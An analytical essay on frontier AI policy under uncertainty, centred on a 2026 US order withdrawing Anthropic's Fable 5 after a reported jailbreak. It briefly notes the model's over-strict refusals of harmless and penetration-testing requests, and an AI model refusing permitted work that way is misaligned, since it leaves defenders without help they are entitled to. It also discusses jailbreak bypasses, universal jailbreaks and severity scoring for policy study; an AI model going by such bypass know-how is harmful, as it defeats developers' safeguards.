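AI companies have themselves acted on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had demonstrated this danger. Some were following "if-then commitments", in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The companies bore much of the burden of this caution themselves, whereas a government that orders a withdrawal imposes the burden on others.

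### Who produces the evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a more partisan argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, including Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and an article in which seventeen researchers wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically miss some risks.

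Part of the bias comes from what companies disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from the episode. Companies may even avoid putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against doing so, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court.

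Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and many of them depend on the industry. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. A lack of published evidence for a danger is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though this doesn't make any particular finding wrong.

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance can be a reason for "process" regulation, which governs how developers go about their work, but not for "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. All 15 of their proposals are process measures, such as registering frontier models with the government, reporting serious incidents, commissioning outside risk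 assessments and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would produce evidence at fairly low cost, so it makes little sense to wait for the evidence before adopting them.

This part of the argument has support among the people it was aimed at. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the article by seventeen researchers, was later a lead writer of a report for Newsom that recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) also concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and wants scientists to pursue both aggressively.

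The argument gives much less support to an order like the one of 12 June. Stopping a company from supplying a model is plainly substantive regulation, and Casper and colleagues say that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone such regulation. Their proposals would have helped earlier, by giving officials documents and independent tests to consult when Amazon called.

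### Do the historical comparisons fit?

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's campaign and later turned against it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

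The tobacco comparison is a good argument for disclosure and independent testing, but a poor example of a government having to act before the evidence existed. One of the quotations in the paper comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence", but Congress already had such evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the report for Newsom, dates the robust evidence on lung cancer to the 1950s. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. The companies' own research had also confirmed the harm.

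Oil companies also told the public that the science of warming was uncertain, despite internal research that Bommasani and colleagues call conclusive. The California report says explicitly that it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. In April 2026 Anthropic did nearly the opposite of the tobacco companies by publicising the dangers of its own product. In June, however, the company argued that the danger was small.

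Early research on the ozone layer is a better match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led others to look for it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But in those cases scientists understood the chemistry or the physics. No comparable theory lets anyone predict from a model's test scores what damage hackers will do with it.

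The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches, which Casper and colleagues say contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. This is a fair caution against treating a clean record as proof of safety. But the warnings were specific, so heeding them would not have meant acting without evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues draw a different lesson from the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines in a day. By then the weaknesses were hard to remove, and many survived as the network became commercial. This supports setting security standards early, but the evidence dilemma also includes the risk of early mistakes in regulation, which could also be hard to reverse.

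Both works also cover only hazards that turned out to be real. Judging a policy of acting early would also require counting the false alarms and what governments spent on them, and neither work does this.

### The decision in numbers

The California report also cites the Stern Review, a study of climate economics for the British government. The review estimated that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1% of world GDP a year, while failing to act could cost between 5% and 20%. With estimates like these, a government can justify acting despite considerable uncertainty. No estimates as good exist for frontier AI, but invented figures can at least show what the decision depends on.

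Suppose officials hear that a model gives attackers a dangerous new ability, and they think there is a 25% chance the claim is true. If it is true, withdrawing the model immediately would avert $4 billion of damage. Withdrawing it would cost $0.4 billion in lost sales and disrupted work, whether or not the claim is true. These figures are illustrative.

If officials withdraw the model at once, they avert $1 billion of damage on average (25% of $4 billion) and pay $0.4 billion, so acting is worth $0.6 billion compared with doing nothing. If they can instead run a reliable test first, assume that 5% of the avertable loss, or $0.2 billion, occurs while they wait. If the test shows that the claim is false, they leave the model alone and pay nothing. If the claim is true, they avert the remaining $3.8 billion at a cost of $0.4 billion, for a gain of $3.4 billion. The claim has a 25% chance of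 being true, so testing first is worth $0.85 billion on average.

The table also includes a government that waits until harm is visible, when 60% of the preventable loss has already occurred. Values are in billions of dollars, relative to never acting.

| Choice | If the claim is true (25%) | If the claim is false (75%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw at once | 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
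| Test first, with 5% of the loss occurring meanwhile | 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Wait for visible harm, with 60% of the loss occurring meanwhile | 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 | 0 | 0.30 |

Testing first spares the government a needless withdrawal in three cases out of four, which saves $0.3 billion on average. But if the claim is true, damage occurs during the test. If the entire $4 billion avoidable loss fell in that period, the average loss from testing would be $1 billion. If 30% of it did, the average loss would be $0.3 billion, which would cancel the saving. Acting at once is therefore better only if more than 30% of the avoidable loss would occur during the test.

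If the test never raises a false alarm, it remains the better choice as long as it catches more than about 71% of real dangers (0.6 divided by 0.85). That is a demanding standard for tests of frontier models, because these tests can easily understate what a model can do.

Acting at once is most attractive when harm is fast and testing is slow. The clearest case is a developer about to publish the weights of a model claimed to be dangerous. If officials test the model only after publication, they may learn that the claim was true when it is too late to withdraw the weights. By contrast, the developer of a hosted model such as Fable 5 can switch it off within hours of a bad result.

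### The inputs nobody knows

Nobody knows the true value of any of these numbers. The 25% depends partly on how far officials should trust whoever made the claim. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests that a shortage of data is only part of the difficulty. It distinguishes between uncertainty where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, and "radical uncertainty", where they cannot even imagine all the events. On that view, a figure like 25% may be little more than a hunch.

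The loss that could be averted is even harder to estimate, because officials would need to know how many attackers would use the new ability, what damage they would do, and how much of that damage they could have done with other tools. The share of the loss that occurs during a test depends on how quickly attackers learn the technique and how long the test takes.

Even the harm from acting is uncertain. A company can estimate its lost sales, but other effects are hard to measure. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune in June that the government's reactive approach had a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. These effects could make a brief withdrawal much more damaging than it looks.

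The arithmetic still helps officials decide which fact to look for. In the example, they can choose between acting and testing with a rough estimate of how much damage could occur before a test is finished, without knowing the exact chance of harm. That damage is often easier to estimate than the total.

### Cheap steps and costly ones

The case for early action is much stronger when the action is cheap. In the example, withdrawing the model costs $400 million and would avert a $4 billion loss if the claim is true, so it is better than doing nothing if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true. If officials instead warned the banks and briefed the people who defend important networks, this would cost $10 million in staff time and avert only a quarter of the loss, or $1 billion. That would be worthwhile if the claim had more than a 1% chance of being true.

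Testing is also less useful before a warning than before a withdrawal. At a 25% chance, warning at once is worth $240 million, while testing first and losing 5% of the benefit in the meantime is worth $235 million. The difference is small, but it favours warning at once, even though the same evidence favoured testing before a withdrawal.

Officials can also issue a warning while they run the test. If the warning prevents a quarter of the damage during the test, the government can justify testing for longer. Immediate withdrawal then becomes the better choice only if about 39% of the avertable loss would otherwise occur during the test, compared with 30% without a warning. A meeting like the one with the bank chiefs in April can therefore be justified with little evidence beyond a developer's own claims.

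A measure that is easy to lift can still do lasting damage. The forecasting group FutureSearch estimated how the withdrawal of Fable 5 had affected Anthropic's finances, then reran its forecasts after the government lifted the controls. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion. The group judged that roughly half to three-quarters of the damage in its bad scenarios would be reversed, but that investors would keep treating export controls as a risk.

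FutureSearch measured the effect on one company, and society's costs may recover at a different rate. But if the same share of the $0.4 billion were recovered whenever a withdrawal proved unnecessary, a false alarm would cost $0.1–0.2 billion, and acting at once would be the better choice if more than 7.5–15% of the avertable loss fell during the test. A government that can undo its measures has a stronger case for acting first, but with only 5% of the loss falling during the test, it should still test first.

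Economists have reasoned similarly about technologies that society cannot easily give up. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that scales up a technology that may prove good or bad, and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both by using the technology and by letting time pass. It wants to scale up faster than is best for society, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

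Holding back a technology preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives, but society loses some benefits if the technology proves good. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator caps how far a firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Their result depends on the assumption that scaling up is irreversible. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening, so the result applies better to releasing a model's weights than to selling access to it. With a hosted model, only what attackers have already done with it is irreversible.

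*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by their urgency and by how widespread and hard to reverse the consequences would be. When a risk is high on both counts, it gives priority to assessing the system before deployment and being ready to intervene afterwards. These measures are more modest than immediate prohibition, and a government that has prepared its tests in advance loses less while it waits for the results.

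### If the imagined loss is large enough

Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the $4 billion in the example were $4 trillion, withdrawing the model would break even at a chance of one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, so an official who wants to ban a product only has to describe a terrible enough outcome.

Comparing immediate withdrawal with testing weakens this objection. If the chance of the loss is one in 10,000, immediate withdrawal is worth nothing on average, because its cost equals its expected benefit. Testing first is worth about $0.38 billion, even if 5% of the loss occurs during the test, because the government will almost always find that it does not need to withdraw anything. A remote but enormous danger is therefore usually a reason to test quickly. But if the imagined loss is about twenty times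 larger, acting at once is better than testing first.

Defenders of early action can also insist that officials consider the possible losses from withdrawing a model as well as from leaving it available. Taking a model away from people who use it to repair software might leave in place a flaw that leads to a disaster. Since speculation about catastrophe could justify either choice, officials have to explain why one catastrophe is more likely than the other.

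A common way to limit precaution is to apply it only above some threshold of probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out a weakness of this approach in the separate debate about protecting AI systems that might be sentient. If people cannot tell whether a system is above the threshold, they cannot be confident that the rule applies to it. Officials would have the same problem if they put the probability of a claim between 5% and 40%, because withdrawal breaks even at 10%, which is inside that range. But the warning breaks even at 1%, so they could issue it without narrowing their estimate. The paper adds that the precautionary principle requires only relatively cheap measures, a restriction that would rule out most uses of it to justify a ban.

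### Temporary measures that last

Critics also worry that emergency measures will stay in place after the emergency ends. An official who lifts a control may be blamed for the next attack, while the burden of keeping it falls mostly on the company and its users. Casper and colleagues concede that regulation tends to expand over time. They reply that if reporting rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

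That argument supports reporting rules well, but it is weaker support for withdrawing a model, because a withdrawal can cut off the evidence that would justify ending it. A model cannot build up a record of safe use when nobody is using it. The problem is smaller if government testers keep their access, as CAISI did while Fable 5 was off the market. The controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days, so they are not an example of a temporary measure that stayed in place. Linthicum worried that the episode would repeat. He expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours and then go through the same thing again six weeks later.

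In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who follows their adjustable cap never has a reason to abandon it later, so the policy works even if nobody trusts the regulator's promises. This only partly answers critics of emergency powers, because it assumes that the regulator wants exactly what society wants, which those critics doubt. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments tie controls to stated conditions and revise them repeatedly, as an alternative to "passive waiting for certainty".

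The simplest protection is an expiry date. When officials order a company to withdraw a model, the date determines who must produce the next piece of evidence. If the order lapses after two weeks, officials have to show by then that the danger is real. Without an expiry date, the company has to persuade officials that its model is safe enough to return. A warning to banks hardly needs an expiry date, because nobody has to lift it.

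## The case for requiring demonstrated, added risk

With an expiry date, officials must prove their case within weeks of acting. Many critics of the June order think officials should have to prove it before they act. On this view, a government should restrict a model only if it can show that the model adds to the risk already posed by other available tools. The developer and outside experts should also be able to challenge the government's evidence.

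US officials themselves relied on the comparison with other tools when they said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On 12 June, Anthropic told them that people could easily get the same results from other models. According to Fortune (2026), the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Outsiders could not settle this factual disagreement because the government had published no evidence.

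### Where the test comes from

Marginal risk became a test for AI policy in a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a method for assessing the danger, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how.
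2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the model adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The method does not always favour release. The 2024 paper applied it to two risks and found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too, but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent, where defence seemed hard. The method's results can also go out of date. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

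The paper warns that the framework is not a complete basis for release decisions, because it doesn't weigh a model's benefits or the harm of withholding it. A model that adds some risk may still be worth releasing if it helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence of added risk is therefore a minimum condition for a restriction, and a government must also show that the restriction would do more good than harm.

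By this method, the public case for the June order was very incomplete. Sacks named a "cyber weapon" as the threat, and an official asserted that other models were less capable. The administration published no evidence of what the bypass added and no account of existing defences or its own uncertainty.

The demand for evidence that others can challenge has a similar basis. Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. A phone call from a trusted company does not meet that definition, but a report that includes the exact prompts could, if other people can run them.

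Supporters of the test generally want governments to seek such evidence rather than wait for it. They want developers and outsiders to test models before release, companies to disclose more of the results, and someone to track harm afterwards. They also want legal protection for researchers who probe models in good faith, since breaking a safeguard usually violates the developer's terms of service. And they favour fixing weak software now, which helps against ordinary hackers even if the AI threat turns out to be small.

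Marginal risk can also determine how much scrutiny a model gets. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Models well below the frontier would get a simplified evaluation. According to the framework, most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

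### The open letter

On 14 June, more than 100 security specialists and technology executives asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls on both models, in a letter published at freefable.org. The signatories, who included Moussouris and Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. They also argued that the bypass allowed only secure code review, which should not count as an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open model Kimi 2.7 could do the same.

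CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws. Not all the signatories opposed regulation. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that helped draft the letter, said in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but it wanted a "more grounded and transparent process".

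The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders thought about current models, but weak evidence about Amazon's finding. In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the paper. She wrote that they were staking their reputations on the conviction that "whatever the paper says", it did not justify weakening defence. That conviction is hard to reconcile with the marginal-risk test, whose supporters would have had to consider a restriction if the paper had shown Fable 5 writing attacks that no other model could produce.

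The claim that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" also conflicts with Anthropic's own account. The developer wrote in its 30 June post that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". Even if the signatories were wrong about this, they could still be right that the bypass released nothing special, because Fable 5's safeguards might have kept blocking the model's strongest abilities. That argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The case for restoring it therefore depended on its value to defenders and on Anthropic's vetting of its users.

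### A guarantee against every jailbreak

Some reports in mid-June suggested that officials wanted Anthropic to make its models impossible to jailbreak, but it is unclear whether they ever formally demanded this. Axios described it as "one option" for ending the dispute and said it might be impossible. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* also discusses the demand conditionally. But an official did complain that Anthropic had released Fable 5 knowing that someone might jailbreak it. Releasing it with that knowledge is a fault only if developers should be able to rule out jailbreaks before release.

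Specialists doubt that any developer can do so. Users make requests in ordinary language, so they can rephrase, disguise or split up a forbidden request in endless ways. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a mathematical proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls three days later.

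Vassilev's proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms of a certain kind can settle every mathematical question without contradiction, and that adding axioms to fill the gaps leaves new gaps. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a similar finite system, so whatever rules the developer adds, some prompt will still get past them. The proof does not identify that prompt or show how long an attacker would need to find it or how much harm it would allow. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying the aim should be to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends constantly searching for weaknesses, updating guardrails regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

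Experience with current models fits the theory. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. In January, Anthropic had tested a defence for over 1,700 hours. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower ones.

If nobody can satisfy a rule, officials have to either ban every model it covers or enforce it selectively. Selective enforcement would leave companies unsure when the rule will be applied and invite suspicion about the officials' motives. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export restrictions on frontier AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

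Anthropic argues that recalls over narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry. This also assumes that every model has such bypasses, which seems right, but the conclusion holds only if officials apply the rule to every model. Officials told Axios that they were concerned with models at Mythos's level or above. Under that narrower rule, weaker models could stay on sale despite their jailbreaks, and a company would risk a recall once its models reached that level.

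Officials may have wanted something more modest, since one source said fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order. A developer can comply with a rule to pause access after each reported bypass, but Fable 5's repair took more than two weeks. If testers found a new narrow bypass every month, the model would be unavailable about half the time.

The government eventually accepted an imperfect safeguard, lifting the controls after Anthropic built a classifier that blocks one technique nearly every time. A workable rule could similarly be based on how many hours skilled testers need to break the safeguards, how serious the results are and how quickly the company responds.

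### Scoring a jailbreak

To apply such a rule, governments and companies need a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A fuller draft followed within days. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

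The rating adds up scores for four properties: capability gain over existing tools, discoverability, breadth (how many targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for) and ease of weaponization (how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack). If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however well known or easy to weaponize it is.

In a minor hypothetical case, a user discovers that a line of nonsense text makes a model point out a textbook flaw in a web form. The trick works every time and soon spreads online, but weaker public models find the same flaw without it. In a severe one, someone posts a prompt that makes the model find unknown flaws in many widely used programs and write working attacks on the first try, which no other available tool can do.

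| Property | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: other models find the same flaw | 4: the output would speed up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Not scored | Highest: many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Highest: one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest: already public |
| Rating | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

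These ratings match Anthropic's own examples, as Mitchell (2026) describes them in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a database attack taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

The calculated rating is a minimum. In the fuller draft, Anthropic allows a higher rating if the formula understates the danger, for instance when a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. But this protection does little if the assessor mistakenly scores the capability gain as zero at the start, because a zero ends the scoring.

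Anthropic's recent dispute with the government was also about capability gain. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would probably score zero. A regulated company therefore drafted a scale that favours its own side of that dispute. The scale could still be good, and CNAS had independently proposed something similar four days earlier. CNAS's "unlocks" measure also rates abilities that are already available as low in severity. CNAS adds a measure of whether the jailbreak keeps working through long conversations and extended autonomous work, and wants CAISI and the NSA to do the assessments.

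Critics have mostly accepted the idea and questioned who will run it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale maintained by the companies it rates will lack credibility, and suggests giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author helped found OWASP's own AI scoring project, so he has an interest too. He also criticises the four properties for ignoring where a model is running, since the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

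He compares the scheme with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws. US agencies long used its scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores did not reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers these factors. A jailbreak score could cause the same problem if officials used it to trigger a ban automatically.

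In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scheme and want other developers to join. But they point out that developers grade the severity of the jailbreaks outsiders report, and look better when the grades are low. They propose a clearinghouse that would receive reports, score them consistently and notify every affected company. Software security has had a coordinating body like this since 1988.

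### What a mistaken restriction costs

The most direct harm of withdrawing a safe model is that its users can no longer do work that depended on it. Moussouris argues that AI helps defenders most when it fixes code, explains the repair and writes a test for it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said these were mainly about Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use these programs to understand and fix flaws.

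An earlier export rule had similar effects. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on controlling exports of weapons and related technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. Moussouris, who later helped the US renegotiate the rule, says the wording accidentally covered sharing information about security flaws and responding to attacks. The negotiators spent years winning exemptions for defenders.

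It is hard to say how much defensive work the June order prevented, because Moussouris and the letter's signatories describe the loss without measuring it. Two of their arguments are also in tension. If other models are nearly as good, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop attackers, but defenders also lose little by switching to those models. If Fable 5 is much better, defenders lose more, but so might attackers. The Glasswing partners have the strongest case, because they lost Mythos 5 and had no equally capable substitute if Anthropic's description of the model was accurate.

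Customers, including those who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security, also had to rebuild their work around other models at a few hours' notice. Anthropic's older models stayed available, which reduced the disruption.

Some problems continued after the models returned. The new classifier made an already strict model refuse harmless requests more often. Fable 5 also refuses penetration testing by design, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems and find the weak points, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably tell who is authorised to do such work. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its author used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, the safeguards passed his request to the weaker Opus 4.8. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the bugs remain. A government that pushes a company to close a harmless bypass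 may therefore leave the public with a less useful model and no extra safety.

### Harm that appears after release

Opponents of the marginal-risk test object that a comparison at release can miss much of the risk a model adds. Users later build new tools around it, combine it with other systems and find uses that no tester tried. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concedes that such a comparison does not settle how much harm an open model could cause later.

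Supporters can reply that a decision not to restrict a hosted model is reversible. The developer can watch for misuse, and the government can restrict the model when evidence of added risk appears. Some attacks may succeed before then, but the model's users are not burdened by a restriction based on a guess.

Published model weights cannot be recalled if a later finding shows that they are dangerous. A government could still require demonstrated, added risk before restricting a model, but ask for much more evidence before release, including attempts to remove the safeguards and to improve the model with further training. If the results remain unclear, the government has to decide who bears the uncertainty. A strict rule that counts only demonstrated risk would let the developer publish, and the rule is hardest to defend in this case.

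### A baseline that keeps rising

Each new model becomes one of the existing tools that the next model is compared with. Suppose that each release lets attackers do 10% more damage than the best tools before it, and that officials restrict only models that add at least 20%. Ten releases in a row would pass, and attackers could then do about 2.6 times as much damage as at the start.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. Established safety-critical industries usually judge a system against fixed criteria for acceptable risk, while AI developers use differing baselines, some of which change over time.

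Anthropic's draft illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have scored high. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The lower score is sensible for a flaw that defenders know about and can repair, but it is less reassuring when the baseline rises because several companies have released models that can find new flaws, since defenders may have no repair ready.

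Officials could compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date. In the example, the second release would then cross the 20% threshold, because two increases of 10% compound to 21%. But banning only that model would leave attackers with the first one, which accounts for almost half of the total increase. A government needs the fixed-date comparison to see when the whole class of models has become too dangerous, and a comparison with current tools to see what banning one model would achieve. If only the fixed-date figure is high, it should look for a measure that covers every comparable model or strengthens the likely targets.

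### Who has to produce the comparison

The marginal-risk test places the burden of proof on the government, but the developer often has the best evidence and a commercial reason not to look for signs of risk. If missing evidence always counts in the developer's favour, the developer gains by not testing. A government can address this by requiring access for its own testers as a condition of release and treating a refusal as grounds for restriction.

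CNAS's proposal would further reduce the dependence on developers. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it and run it against models from other companies. For a bypass like Amazon's, this needs little help from the developer, because officials already have the report and the comparison models are on the market. Testing an unreleased model without the developer's help is much harder. In April, Anthropic alone decided who could run Mythos Preview, so officials who wanted to know what the model added to existing tools had to rely on the company's figures or ask for access.

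## The case for discounting claims by interested parties

Officials who depend on a company's figures, as they did with Mythos Preview in April, must decide how far to believe the company. Some critics think they should hardly believe it at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People who make claims about an AI model gain if others believe them.
2. Their listeners usually cannot check.
3. A claim that someone would make whether or not it was true tells the listener nothing.
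4. So such claims should have little effect on policy until somebody independent has tested them.

Soon after the April announcement, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until others can verify it. He was reacting to coverage such as a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, who called Anthropic's decision to withhold the model a "terrifying warning sign". Newport replied that language models had been exploiting software flaws for years, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown ones. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport saw this as solid but incremental progress, although Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

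Some of Newport's evidence against Anthropic also came from people with a commercial interest. He cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the security researcher Stanislav Fort, who both said that small open models could find flaws Anthropic had advertised. A reader pointed out in the comments that both were describing the same experiment, by Fort's company Aisle, which has its own AI product for finding bugs. Aisle had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. If officials discount every interested party, they have to discount some of the sceptics too.

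### How far a claim should move a listener

A hypothetical example shows how much weight to give a claim by an interested party. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability. The developer will announce the ability 90% of the time if the model has it, and still 30% of the time if it doesn't, because the announcement attracts attention either way.

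In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a particular ability. Developers announce it for 90 of those models and falsely announce it for 270 of the other 900. Of the 360 announcements, 90 are true, so an official who hears one should raise the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 10% to 25%. If developers were equally likely to announce the ability whether or not a model had it, only 10% of announcements would be true, and the estimate should not change.

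| Kind of claim | How often people make it if it is true | How often if it is false | Estimate after hearing it, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Brings its maker attention | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Costs its maker sales | 50% | 5% | 53% |

The result depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. A speaker's interest makes a claim less informative because it makes false claims more common, but it does not make any particular claim false. The third premise of the argument is therefore an extreme case. A company that expects outsiders to eventually test its model has some reason not to invent an ability. The last row shows why a claim against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than one that serves it, even if people make such claims less often.

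A second claim helps only if it is independent of the first. If another company tested the model separately and its announcements were just as reliable, its claim would raise the estimate from 25% to 50%. If it was only repeating the first company, the estimate should stay at 25%. Newport mistakenly treated a repeated claim as independent evidence when he counted Aisle's experiment twice.

Officials who discount a claim also still have to decide what to do about it. In the earlier example of a model that might allow $4 billion of damage, withdrawing the model broke even at a 10% chance that the claim was true, and a warning broke even at 1%. An official who gives the developer's word no weight still puts the chance at 10%, and should still send the warning. Discounting is therefore a much stronger argument against bans than against briefings or tests.

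### What developers gain from alarming claims

A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic talks about risk and regulation much more than its main rival, OpenAI. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of words in the two companies' statements, posts and articles in 2026. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and its chief executive concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. The count does not distinguish sincere warnings from advertising, since both use the same words.

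Alarm may also lead to rules that burden rivals. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, as Rozenshtein recounts. A large company that already pays for extensive testing could comply with such a rule more easily than a small competitor. But Anthropic was the first company to have a model blocked, and critics told the Financial Times that its own warnings had helped bring this about. If so, the warnings hurt Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence that they were sincere, because the company may not have expected the harm when it made them.

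The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a better test, because Anthropic knew it was giving up sales. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and David Lie criticized how little the company had disclosed. They wrote that the public had seen a "highlight reel", and asked how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. Researchers who examined similar models had found that the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported convincing flaws in patched code. Yet Schneier and Lie called the decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness".

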